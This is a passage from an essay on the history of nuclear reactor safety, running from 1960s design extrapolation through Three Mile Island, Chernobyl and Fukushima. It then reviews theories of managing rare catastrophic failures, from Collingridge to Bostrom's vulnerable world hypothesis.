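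### Design by extrapolation

In 1963 General Electric offered to build the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million. The company expected to lose money on it, and did, but the offer started a rush of orders. (From here on, megawatts mean electrical output.)

| Year | Reactors ordered in the US | Nuclear share of new generating capacity ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 4 | 17% |
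| 1966 | 20 | 36% |
| 1967 | 31 | 49% |
| 1968 | 17 | 47% |

The plants also got bigger, because a large plant costs less per unit of power. During the late 1960s, standard designs grew from 500 to 800 and then 1,000 megawatts, while operating experience was still limited to units of about 200 megawatts or less. Utilities placed the 51 orders of 1966 and 1967 with no operating experience of commercial reactors even half as large as the biggest new designs. By the time Oyster Creek started up in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger units, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts.

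Engineers called this "design by extrapolation". They had been enlarging coal plants in the same way since the early 1950s, and it seemed to work until the mid-1960s, when the biggest coal units began to have problems too. Walker and Wellock quote a utility executive who had "hoped the new machines would run just like the old ones". The companies were making much the same mistake as the designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, but with dozens of machines at once.

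The AEC could not keep up with the paperwork or the engineering. Between 1965 and 1970, its regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its caseload grew by about 600%. The average construction permit review lengthened from roughly one year to more than 18 months, and utilities complained bitterly about the delay.

### When containment was no longer certain to hold

In 1966, while reviewing large new reactors for Dresden and Indian Point, the safety committee's experts saw that a core meltdown might breach the containment building. They were confident that a small reactor's building would hold even if the core melted through the steel vessel around it. But a large core gives off far more decay heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged their containment buildings in proportion. The molten fuel might melt through the concrete floor, or set off a steam or chemical explosion that broke the walls.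 The problem became known as the "China syndrome", after a joke that the fuel would keep going to China.

Some members of the committee wanted stronger containment. General Electric proposed making the emergency cooling so reliable that the core would never melt. In October 1967 an AEC task force sided with the industry, although it accepted that a melted core could break through containment if the cooling failed. A 1965 draft of the AEC's design rules had required containment to survive a complete failure of emergency cooling, but the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin".

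Distance and containment limit the harm from an accident. Emergency cooling makes a meltdown less likely but does little to limit the harm once a core has melted and broken out. For the largest accidents, safety now depended mainly on keeping the probability of failure extremely low, and the Planning Research Corporation's result had just shown that no realistic amount of operating experience could confirm that the probability was that low. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later wrote that reactor safety had become "probabilistic". After 1966, supporters of nuclear power could no longer argue that the public would be safe even after the worst accident, so they had to argue that it would not happen.

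Emergency cooling was almost untested. The AEC had planned a test reactor in Idaho to study what happens when coolant escapes, and hoped to have it ready by 1965. It was still under construction in 1969, partly because the AEC had moved money to the fast breeder, a reactor that makes new fuel as it runs. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. Steam pressure blocked the water, and about 90% of it ran out through the break without reaching the core.

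The test showed that the AEC's calculation methods could not predict what emergency cooling would do. It did not show that real systems would fail, because a power reactor's core is 144 inches long and differs from the model in other ways. The AEC tried to withhold the results, even from Congress, while it worked out a response.

The AEC issued interim cooling standards in 1971, and opponents of new plants used the uncertainty to contest licences. At public hearings on permanent standards, which began in January 1972, opponents accused the agency of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with its position. Even the agency's allies in Congress began to talk of breaking it up. The final rule, issued at the end of 1973, lowered the maximum allowed temperature of the fuel's metal casing in a calculated accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, among other changes. Indian Point's first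 reactor closed because modifying it to comply was nearly impossible. In 1975 the new NRC took over regulation.

Adaptation took about seven years, from the discovery of the problem to a tested legal standard for emergency cooling. Utilities ordered 68 reactors in the first three of those years.

### Estimating a disaster without having one

Engineers couldn't wait for meltdowns to learn how often they happen, but they could estimate the chance of one from the failures of pumps and valves, which happen often. They did this by drawing a fault tree, a method that Bell Labs developed for the American missile programme in 1962. The tree starts with a disaster, such as no water reaching the core, and works back through everything that could cause it. The engineer multiplies the probabilities of failures where several parts must fail together, and adds them where any one failure is enough. Adding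 is accurate enough when the probabilities are small.

If a reactor has two emergency pumps that each fail independently once in 100 attempts, both fail together once in 10,000. If both pumps also depend on one cable that fails once in 1,000 attempts, the cooling fails about once in 900. An analyst who overlooks the cable would underestimate the risk of cooling failure by a factor of eleven.

Arguments over control rods failing to go in showed how wrong such estimates could be. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the safety committee, estimated that the rods failed about once in 1,000 attempts, allowing for a single fault that could disable all the backups together. A manufacturing defect had already disabled all the backups at a reactor in West Germany. General Electric put the odds of the resulting accident at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC,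 called this "nonsense". Other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain settled on between one in 100 and one in 10,000, but the dispute went on for another 15 years.

By 1971 a senator was demanding the unpublished update of WASH-740, and the AEC promised a new study instead. Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agreed to lead it in 1972. Hanauer had wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Nearly 60 experts worked on the study, and the NRC published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, or WASH-1400.

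The WASH-1400 study estimated one core-damage accident in every 20,000 reactor-years, according to *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, an online essay about the report. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had previously estimated the chance of the most severe class of accident at one in 100 million. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since a damaged core may not release much radioactivity. Still, the AEC had commissioned the study to reassure the public, and its estimate made core damage look far more likely than officials had been willing to consider.

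Critics attacked WASH-1400 for incomplete data, calculation errors and misleading comparisons with other risks, and in 1979 the NRC withdrew part of its endorsement. The overall risk estimate deserved much of this criticism, because a fault tree includes only the failures that analysts think of. The ranking of dangers has held up better. The AEC's rules concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but WASH-1400 found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk.

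### Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island

In March 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to the foam sealing around some electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one of the two reactors it affected, according to the NRC. Backups are of little use when their cables burn together, as Epler's argument had implied six years earlier. New fire rules were introduced after the accident.

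Regulators generally acted on warnings that they could address with more equipment or a new procedure. After 1966 they required extra emergency cooling, and after Browns Ferry better fire protection. When the sensible response was to wait for more information, they usually went ahead. In 1956 the safety committee warned that it did not know enough to call a fast breeder near Detroit safe, but the AEC gave the owners a construction permit anyway. One commissioner explained that waiting might delay an important programme. The AEC also went on licensing larger reactors while its own cooling experiments fell years behind schedule. The main exception was its informal refusal to allow reactors in city centres.

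On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor had a capacity of about 900 megawatts and had been in commercial service for three months. It shut down as it should. A relief valve opened to release pressure and stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. Emergency cooling started automatically. The operators misread their instruments, thought there was too much water in the system and turned the cooling down. Over the next few hours, heat from radioactive decay melted about half the core.

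The molten fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel, and the containment building held back nearly all of the radioactivity. Emergency cooling had started on time, after years of argument about whether it would work, but the operators had reduced its flow.

American power reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years by then, although readers of the essay on WASH-1400 argued for a higher count, perhaps because they included other countries. If WASH-1400's estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year was right, the chance of any core damage in 500 reactor-years was about 2.5%. One accident is too little evidence to reject the estimate, especially as Rasmussen's team had analysed reactors of other designs, but it made the estimate look optimistic.

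In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had also turned down the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at only 9% power, and the operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes, before it caused any damage. An engineer at the manufacturer then wrote memos urging clearer instructions for operators, but the company had not sent out new instructions by the time of the Three Mile Island meltdown. General reform of operator training came only after that accident, which ruined the reactor but killed nobody directly.

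## Nuclear power after 1979: rarer accidents, very unequal costs

Two weeks after the meltdown at Three Mile Island, President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission, chaired by John Kemeny, to investigate it. That autumn, the Kemeny Commission (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979) reported that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident a minor incident if not for human failures.

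The Commission blamed more than the operators. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Training had barely covered serious accidents. Engineers had neglected small leaks, the danger WASH-1400 had pointed to. Such leaks give operators time to help or to make things worse. *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* (Blandford and May, 2012) reports that the type of relief valve that stuck open had already failed eleven times elsewhere, but utilities had not shared the information.

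The Commission also thought that success had made people complacent, just as it had made bridge designers stop thinking about wind. After years without an injury to the public, people had become convinced that plants were safe enough. Utilities worked so hard to comply with the regulator's rules that they equated compliance with safety.

### Inspection by rivals

Within nine months of the accident, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that inspects their plants. Its first chief executive was a retired admiral from the nuclear navy, which had an excellent safety record. INPO's inspection teams include staff from other companies' plants. Their reports are confidential, but according to slides from CSIS, a Washington think tank, a plant's rating affects its insurance premiums and pressure from INPO can lead to a shutdown. Reliabilityweb's *Learning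 from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* reports that the chief executives meet privately once a year and see their companies ranked from best to worst.

Companies rarely submit to this willingly, and some members resisted for the first five years. But all the members had a strong reason to stay, because a meltdown at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Devanney, a fierce critic of the government regulator, adds that the Price-Anderson Act had by then made the utilities insure one another against accidents.

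Utilities also built full-scale simulators of their control rooms and rewrote their emergency instructions. The NRC stationed at least two inspectors at every site and required plants to report serious events immediately. It also relied much more on probabilistic risk assessment, the fault-tree method behind WASH-1400, to find each plant's weak points. In 1988 it issued a rule on the loss of all alternating-current power, which risk studies had identified as a remaining danger.

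The median American plant had 7.3 unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and none in 1998, 1999 or 2000, according to *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by NEI, the industry's lobby. The average estimated core damage frequency fell tenfold from the early 1990s, though part of that fall came from better models rather than safer plants. When NEI's analysts kept the NRC's models fixed and updated only the data on equipment failures and other triggering events, the estimates for six types of reactor fell by factors of 2.7 to 6.8. The estimate for the most improved type fell from about one in 10,000 per reactor-year to one in 69,000.

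Unlike the number of shutdowns, core damage frequency is a calculated estimate, and operating experience can barely test it. North American reactors ran for 4,212 reactor-years from 1980 to 2014 without another meltdown. By the previous section's arithmetic, this shows with 95% confidence only that the chance of a meltdown was below about one in 1,400 per reactor-year.

The reforms may have been less thorough than the averages suggest. The watchdog group POGO complained in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that some "high priority" safety issues had stayed open for nearly 20 years. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where operators had turned down the cooling in 1977, found that corrosion had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid. The lid was more than six inches thick, but in places only three-eighths of an inch of steel lining remained. INPO and the NRC had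 both missed the corrosion, and prosecutors charged two former employees and a contractor with concealing evidence.

Blandford and May noticed that companies were quicker to make changes that also helped a plant run efficiently, such as standard procedures, than to spend money protecting against an uncertain disaster, such as a flood. American plants ran at 62.7% of their capability in 1980 and 91.1% in 2000. Many of the reforms therefore paid for themselves, whereas a higher sea wall does so only if there is a flood.

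### Chernobyl and Fukushima

In April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine were running a test when the reactor's power surged and an explosion tore it open. The reactor had no full containment building. In this design, boiling the cooling water could increase the power, and so could inserting the control rods that were meant to stop the reaction. An event at Leningrad in 1975 and measurements at a Lithuanian plant in 1983 had pointed to the faults, but the people who received the reports did not understand their significance.

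The world's nuclear operators then founded an international version of INPO, the World Association of Nuclear Operators. It has no real authority over its members and mainly shares information.

However, information doesn't always cross borders. In December 1999, a storm flooded the Le Blayais plant in France and knocked out some of its safety equipment. The owner had planned to raise the sea wall but delayed the work. After a seven-year review, the owner spent about €110 million improving flood protection at French plants. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) did not do the same at Fukushima Daiichi, although the Japanese regulator had warned it about protecting its backup power.

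On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami flooded its emergency generators. Without cooling, decay heat melted the cores of three reactors, and hydrogen explosions wrecked several reactor buildings. People called the tsunami a once-in-a-thousand-years event, but if 100 coastal plants each faced an independent risk of that size, one would flood about every ten years on average.

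NEI's calculations also show how much such estimates depend on what analysts include. One of the lowest, about one in 212,000 per reactor-year, is for an American plant with a BWR 4, the same General Electric series as two of the three reactors that melted down at Fukushima. The estimate may be right for the American plant, but the safety of the Fukushima reactors depended on their sea wall.

The Fukushima accident appears to have had a small direct effect on public health, but its economic cost was very large and keeps rising. Japan's government estimated the cost at 11 trillion yen in 2013 and 21.5 trillion yen, then about $188 billion, in 2016 (Reuters, *Japan doubles Fukushima disaster-related cost to 21.5 trillion yen*, 2016). A more recent estimate of 23.4 trillion yen (Guavanews, *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Estimated to Cost ¥23.4 Trillion*, 2026) may also be too low. Japan's state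 auditors warned in November 2026 that decommissioning could cost considerably more than planned (Ziegler, *Japans Rechnungshof warnt vor steigenden Kosten für die Stilllegung von Fukushima*, 2026). TEPCO does not expect to start removing the melted fuel on a large scale before fiscal 2037 (The Nation (Thailand), *TEPCO books 903-B.-yen special loss over N-plant decommissioning*). More than 22,600 people were still displaced in May 2026 (Caixin, *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手*, 2026).

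Estimates for Chernobyl vary far more. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, put the damage at $32 billion in 2013 dollars. They value each death at $6 million, so about 5,300 deaths would account for the whole sum, before counting lost farmland or resettlement. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the three worst-affected countries, reported in 2005 that government estimates from the 1990s ran to hundreds of billions of dollars over two decades.

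### How unequal the losses are

Wheatley and colleagues collected 174 accidents at nuclear facilities from 1946 to 2014 that each killed someone or caused at least $50,000 of damage. This extended the data behind the earlier study that found a 70% fall in incidents after Chernobyl. They added up the costs of cleanup, evacuation, lost property, fines and deaths, and focused on losses above $20 million because smaller ones often go unreported.

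The fitted rate of such losses fell from about 16 per 1,000 reactor-years in 1970 to a best estimate of two or three in 2014. Most of that drop had come by the late 1980s, and the data show no clear fall since. The typical loss also shrank, but the largest one grew.

| Losses above $20 million | Before 1980 | 1980–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of accidents | 44 | 59 |
| Median loss | $283 million | $77 million |
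| Largest loss | $8.2 billion (Rocky Flats, 1957) | $166 billion (Fukushima, 2011) |

Fukushima accounts for about 60% of all the damage in the dataset, and Fukushima and Chernobyl together account for about 70%. If Chernobyl really cost hundreds of billions, Fukushima's share is smaller, but the combined share is larger.

The losses since 1980 roughly follow a Pareto distribution, a curve that describes very unequal quantities such as large fortunes:

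chance that a loss exceeds x = (x / $20 million)^−0.55

A loss ten times as large is therefore only about 3.5 times as rare, because 10^0.55 is about 3.5. It therefore adds about 2.8 times as much to the expected loss. Each further tenfold increase in size adds 2.8 times as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit and the average loss is mathematically infinite.

Real losses have some limit because the Earth is finite, but the average depends almost entirely on where an analyst sets that limit. If no accident could be worse than Fukushima, the world's reactors would lose about $1.5 billion a year on average. If an accident could be up to 100 times worse, they would lose between $11 billion and $20 billion a year. Decades of ordinary accidents provide very little evidence about which estimate is right.

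Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the largest accidents may be even worse than this curve implies. They call these accidents "dragon kings", extremes that some runaway process pushes far beyond the pattern of smaller events. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015), also by Wheatley and Sornette, reaches the same conclusion.

The evidence for dragon kings is weak. In the radiation data, it rests on four releases, including Three Mile Island, which the dataset ranks above Fukushima. The scale counts total radioactivity regardless of the substance or where it goes, but the President's Commission found that the release at Three Mile Island had negligible effects on health. For costs, the statistical test gives a p-value of around 0.1, which is too weak to persuade a skeptic.

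The dataset has other weaknesses. Its sources are in English and probably cover Soviet accidents poorly. The largest early loss was at Rocky Flats, a nuclear weapons factory, so it is weak evidence about power stations. The third-costliest event, at $15.5 billion, is a 1995 accident at Tsuruga in Japan for which the dataset lists no radiation release.

It is also hard to say whether the danger of extreme losses grew after 1979. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that better safety may have suppressed moderate accidents but made extreme ones larger, though the American reforms could hardly have caused the Chernobyl explosion. The absence of larger losses before 1980 may also have been luck. If the later curve had applied then, there would have been about a one-in-five chance that none of 44 accidents was costlier than Rocky Flats. There is much better evidence that losses are extremely unequal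 than that this inequality changed.

### Prediction against experience

Five commercial power reactors have suffered severe core damage, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. This count excludes experimental reactors and a few smaller accidents in which some fuel melted. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the World Today* puts total operating experience at around 20,000 reactor-years, so about one reactor has been severely damaged per 4,000 reactor-years. Counting accidents instead of reactors, the rate is about one per 6,700. The German safety organisation GRS counts 415 operating reactors worldwide, each of which adds about one reactor-year annually. If no other core melts before the total reaches 21,000, the rates will fall to one per 4,200 and one per 7,000.

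WASH-1400's estimate of one accident per 20,000 reactor-years implied about one accident so far. If the estimate were right, the chance of three or more would be about 8%. It looks too low, but three accidents are too few to be sure. Counting five reactors instead of three accidents lowers the probability to below 0.4%, but that calculation treats the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent when one tsunami caused all of them.

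The world average could also mislead someone choosing a reactor today. It includes early plants, operators without simulators and the Soviet design that exploded, so it probably overstates the danger at a well-run modern plant, but it could understate the danger elsewhere. According to the IAEA's *Age Distribution*, nearly half of operating reactors are at least 40 years old, and their parts may wear out in ways not seen in younger plants. Countries new to nuclear power have no operating experience of their own, and climate change may make floods more frequent at sites whose defences were designed for past flood patterns.

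### Did society adapt too much?

Some critics think the world learned the wrong lesson from these accidents. David Okrent, a former member of the American safety committee, said of safety spending, "If you're not [pursuing safety] cost-effectively, you're killing people." Nuclear plants compete mainly with fuels that kill through air pollution, so a rule that prevents a few radiation deaths can cause more deaths than it prevents if it makes utilities burn coal instead.

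No one began building a nuclear plant in the United States between 1978 and 2013. During the 1970s, regulators had repeatedly ordered changes to half-built plants, including 64 changes at one reactor by 1976, and building times had doubled from about four years to about eight. After Fukushima, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors, which had supplied more than 30% of its electricity, and Germany returned to an early phase-out of nuclear power.

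Wheatley and colleagues, who are not advocates for the nuclear industry, cite a World Health Organization estimate that fine-particle pollution kills seven million people a year. Most of this pollution does not come from power stations that reactors could have replaced, but even 1% of the deaths would be 70,000 a year, more than the 45,000 in the worst case of the unpublished 1965 study. Like the harm from leaded petrol, these deaths are hard to trace to a source, which helps explain why they caused less alarm than Three Mile Island.

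Defenders of strict regulation can answer that utilities had stopped breaking ground on new plants before the Three Mile Island accident, though many plants were still under construction. Many of the expensive changes came because utilities had ordered dozens of large reactors before anyone knew how to make them safe. Settling the rules on smaller plants first would have avoided much of the rebuilding. Regulators also had good reason to be suspicious of utilities. In 2026 the president of Chubu Electric announced that he and the chairperson would resign because the company had spent years manipulating earthquake safety data for two reactors, according to Japan Today's *Chubu Electric Power execs resign over falsified quake safety data*. Blandford and May attribute Japan's nuclear shutdown after Fukushima at least as much to lost trust in companies and government as to the direct effects of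 the accident.

This is a reasonable defence of demanding rules for new plants. It is a weaker defence of closing reactors that run safely, because the money to build them has already been spent and other power stations, often burning fossil fuels, have to replace them at once. Japan has partly reversed course. It has restarted 15 reactors since 2011, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026).

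### Why frequency and cost moved separately

The meltdowns at Three Mile Island and at each Fukushima reactor count equally toward core damage frequency. Yet Wheatley and colleagues estimate the damage at $2.8 billion for Three Mile Island and $166 billion for Fukushima, about sixty times as much. Reactor size does not explain the difference, since each of the three reactors that melted at Fukushima was smaller than the one at Three Mile Island. Most of the difference arose because the containment building at Three Mile Island held after the fuel melted, while those at Fukushima failed.

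INPO and the simulators mainly prevent meltdowns. Limiting the damage after one requires strong buildings and a well-rehearsed evacuation. The President's Commission found almost no detailed emergency plans in the towns around Three Mile Island. The official protection zone extended two miles from the reactor, but the NRC was considering evacuating people up to 20 miles away. American regulators expanded emergency planning after the accident. At Fukushima 32 years later, the public and the people managing the accident still did not get information on the spread of radioactivity in time, partly because the organisation that held it answered to a different ministry.

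Part of the reason is how much practice people get. In some years of the 1980s, American operators had more than 250 unplanned shutdowns to learn from, and by the late 2010s they had fewer than 50 a year. Operators get far less practice with core meltdowns, because the world's commercial plants have had three since 1979, each in a different country.

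## Theories of learning from failure, 1980 to 2019

After Three Mile Island, several social scientists asked how a society should handle technologies whose worst failures are too rare and too harmful to learn from by trial and error, and they reached different answers during the 1980s. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a harder version of the question, in which a single discovery would be enough to ruin civilisation.

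### Keeping decisions easy to correct

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. Later they can see the harm, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). In his example, carmakers could easily have changed the car's design in 1908, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Once everyone could see the pollution, too many other technologies depended on the car for its design to be changed easily.

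Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct rather than better forecasting, which he thought would not solve this problem. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes the definition of such a decision, which is that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can correct it quickly and at little expense. In other words, designers should aim for a short adaptation lag and a low cost of failure before they know what will go wrong.

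Some technologies are hard to correct because they come in large, expensive units that take years to build and need special infrastructure. Collingridge found these features in nuclear power, high-rise housing, big irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. If utilities order ten reactors a year and each takes six years to build, they will have ordered 60 before the first one produces electricity. If each took one year, they would have ordered only ten. Utilities order the same number of reactors each year in both cases, but with the longer build time they commit six times as much money to an untested design.

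Sometimes a mistake is never discovered. Energy planners fear shortages more than spare capacity, so they build for a generous forecast of demand. Consumers then adjust to the plentiful supply, and the forecast comes true. A mistake can also persist when a single expert dominates a field, as Robert Kehoe did with research on lead in the 1930s. According to Genus and Stirling, his findings determined a mistaken limit for safe exposure, which helps explain why leaded petrol lasted so long.

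Correctability costs money, and Croy objects that Collingridge gives no way to decide how much to spend on it. Someone who could not foresee air pollution in 1908 could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. The mistakes may turn out to be trivial, and in an emergency, such as the search for an AIDS cure, delay may be worse than inflexibility. Croy would require only that some of the options under development be easy to correct.

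This is a good objection to putting correctability above everything else. It is weaker when a utility is choosing between two similar plants, because the utility knows their size and building time before ordering. Collingridge's remedy also can't help with an irrecoverable failure, which is the bigger problem.

### Accidents that more safeguards may not prevent

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another outside the normal sequence of production, including in ways nobody designed. In a tightly coupled system, there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items" (quoted from the book in *When Accidents Are Normal*), so trouble in one part reaches the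 next before anyone can step in.

Perrow called accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, however rare they are. A nuclear plant is one such system, and its operators may have only minutes to deal with a failure they don't understand. A dam is also tightly coupled, so the valley floods at once if it breaks, but a dam is fairly simple and everyone can see why it failed. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a lecturer falls ill, the class can meet next week.

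Engineers usually respond to an accident by adding a safeguard, but the safeguard is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. At Chernobyl, the operators were testing a safety system when they lost control of the reactor. The fast breeder reactor near Detroit, which the safety committee had worried about in 1956, is a clearer case. Its builders added zirconium plates inside the reactor vessel as a late safety measure. In 1966 a plate came loose and blocked coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

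Adding safeguards could defeat their purpose, as an invented example shows. Suppose a plant with no safeguards would have one serious accident every 1,000 years. Each safeguard stops 90% of those accidents, but also causes a new accident every 2,000 years that the other safeguards can't stop.

| Safeguards | Original accidents per 1,000 years | New accidents per 1,000 years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
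| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Two | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 |

The first safeguard makes the plant safer, but adding the second makes it slightly more dangerous than it was with none. Real safeguards may be much better than these, and a simple one, such as a thick containment wall, rarely causes an accident. So the example is a reason to prefer simple safeguards rather than to stop adding them.

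Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons but keep and improve aircraft and chemical plants. If he was right about complex systems, learning can reduce failures only to a certain point. Beyond that, society can reduce its losses only by limiting the use of these systems or making each failure less harmful.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including the political scientist Todd La Porte, studied organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organisations. Their crews train constantly and check one another's work. In an emergency, the person who knows most about the problem can take charge regardless of rank. People get credit for admitting mistakes. When a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the flight deck, officers diverted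 the airborne aircraft until someone found the tool, and then commended the sailor.

Airliners and American reactors have both become much safer since 1984, which supports the Berkeley researchers. But this doesn't refute Perrow, because he gave no accident rate to compare with the record. High reliability also takes a lot of practice, which carrier crews get every day at sea. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) report that La Porte himself cautioned that the same requirements will be hard to meet for other risky technologies. They consider air traffic control an exception, because people have nearly complete information about it and it can fail in only a limited number of ways.

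### Caution first, then experiments

Morone and Woodhouse wanted to know why civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States despite several close calls. They first assumed that regulators had done their job badly, and were surprised by how sensible the regulators' methods were. At their best, regulators protected people against the worst outcome before knowing how likely it was. The regulators then tested the danger, starting with the most serious possibilities, and changed the rules as they learned.

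Gene research came closest to this ideal. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg proposed putting DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might infect a laboratory worker and start an epidemic, so Berg cancelled the experiment. In 1974 a committee of scientists called for a halt to the riskiest experiments, and researchers complied. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds American medical research, issued safety rules that banned six types of experiment and required special laboratories for other risky ones. For the more dangerous work, researchers also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do little harm.

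With these protections in place, scientists could test for the danger. Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion of the weakened bacteria, all of which died within days. Other researchers tried to make a dangerous organism by putting viral DNA into the bacteria, which they then gave to mice. Only one of 13 combinations caused illness, and it did so much less often than the virus alone would have. A few critics replied that even this one combination was a new route for disease. Most scientists found the results reassuring, and by the spring of 1982 the NIH no longer banned any type of experiment.

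Nobody could test the risks of nuclear reactors as thoroughly as those of gene research. Melting down a large reactor on purpose would be dangerous and would show only one of the many ways a meltdown can unfold. Reactor rules became stricter while those for gene research loosened.

With pesticides, regulators mostly waited for harm and then reacted, which worked better than Morone and Woodhouse had expected. Beekeepers noticed that their bees were dying soon after farmers began spraying in the 1870s. Entomologists put a net over a tree and its bees, sprayed it, and confirmed the cause. By the 1890s, advisers were telling farmers to spray after the trees had finished blooming. But convincing evidence against the insecticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate, and by the 1980s American companies were using more than 60,000 chemicals, far too many to watch closely. A 1976 law required manufacturers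 to notify the government at least 90 days before producing a new chemical.

Morone and Woodhouse conclude that ordinary trial and error needs bearable errors and fairly prompt, clear feedback, and that regulators should try to create these conditions where they are missing. Containment can make an error bearable. If feedback is slow, people can try several methods at once, as the wartime atomic bomb project did to enrich uranium. If it is hard to tell what caused a result, a pilot programme may help. This is probably the most useful advice in any of these books for advocates of small steps, because they can use it to decide what to prepare before the next step.

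Morone and Woodhouse admit that the good record was also partly luck, and they left out weapons and deliberate harm. They were pessimistic about the greenhouse effect, which no country could contain or solve alone. Fossil fuels were too useful to give up quickly, and some regions might gain from a warmer climate. Lack of time was not the problem, since scientists had given decades of warning.

### The cost of demanding proof of safety

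The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), argued that taking risks usually makes life safer. He compared two strategies, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation aims to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. *Carrying the Fire* quotes his description of it as "a mode of control by a central mind". Resilience means recovering from harm and learning to cope better next time.

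Anticipation becomes what Wildavsky called "trial without error" when nobody may try anything until they have shown it is safe, which they often can't do without trying it. This requirement also prolongs existing dangers, since a new drug or machine may be safer than the one it would replace. Precautions also cost money that people could have spent on better food, doctors or housing. *Risks in the Modern World*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group that campaigns against regulation, summarises Wildavsky's minimum test for a safety rule as whether it saves more people than it kills.

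According to cost estimates in Morone and Woodhouse, highway safety programmes cost about $140,000 for each life saved, while devices that remove hydrogen from reactors cost about $3 billion. For the price of saving one life with the devices, the government could have saved about 21,000 on the roads. However, the $3 billion figure depends on how often reactors melt down, which nobody could measure, and hydrogen later exploded at Fukushima. Wildavsky's test works well for common dangers but poorly for rare disasters, where nobody can count the lives a precaution will save.

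Wildavsky did accept that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Ten years earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), he and Weiner had imagined a society so fragile that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe. They wrote that such a society would need to anticipate the difficulties it could not recover from.

Wildavsky and the advocates of precaution therefore disagree mainly about how many technologies belong in this exceptional class. A good reason to keep the class small is that people can imagine far more disasters than will ever happen, and guarding against all of them would leave few resources for the one they didn't imagine. But they have to decide which technologies belong in the class before a failure happens, and resilience won't help them if they leave out a technology whose failure is irrecoverable.

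### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People can't put a ball back, because they can't uninvent a technology. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls do some harm or have mixed effects, and a black ball by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

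Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, the police can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, and no world authority can reliably make states cooperate. Among billions of people, a few will also want mass destruction. Bostrom counts as devastation any disaster at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, so civilisation might recover from some of them. He argues that nobody has good grounds to dismiss the hypothesis, but he does not claim that it is true.

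Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | Who causes the disaster | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Researchers who don't know about a hidden danger | The first atomic bomb test, if it had set fire to the atmosphere |
| 1 | Individuals or small groups who want destruction | Nuclear bombs that anyone could make at home |
| 2a | Powerful states with an incentive to attack | Weapons that reward whoever strikes first |
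| 2b | Many people who each do a little damage | A much more severe version of global warming |

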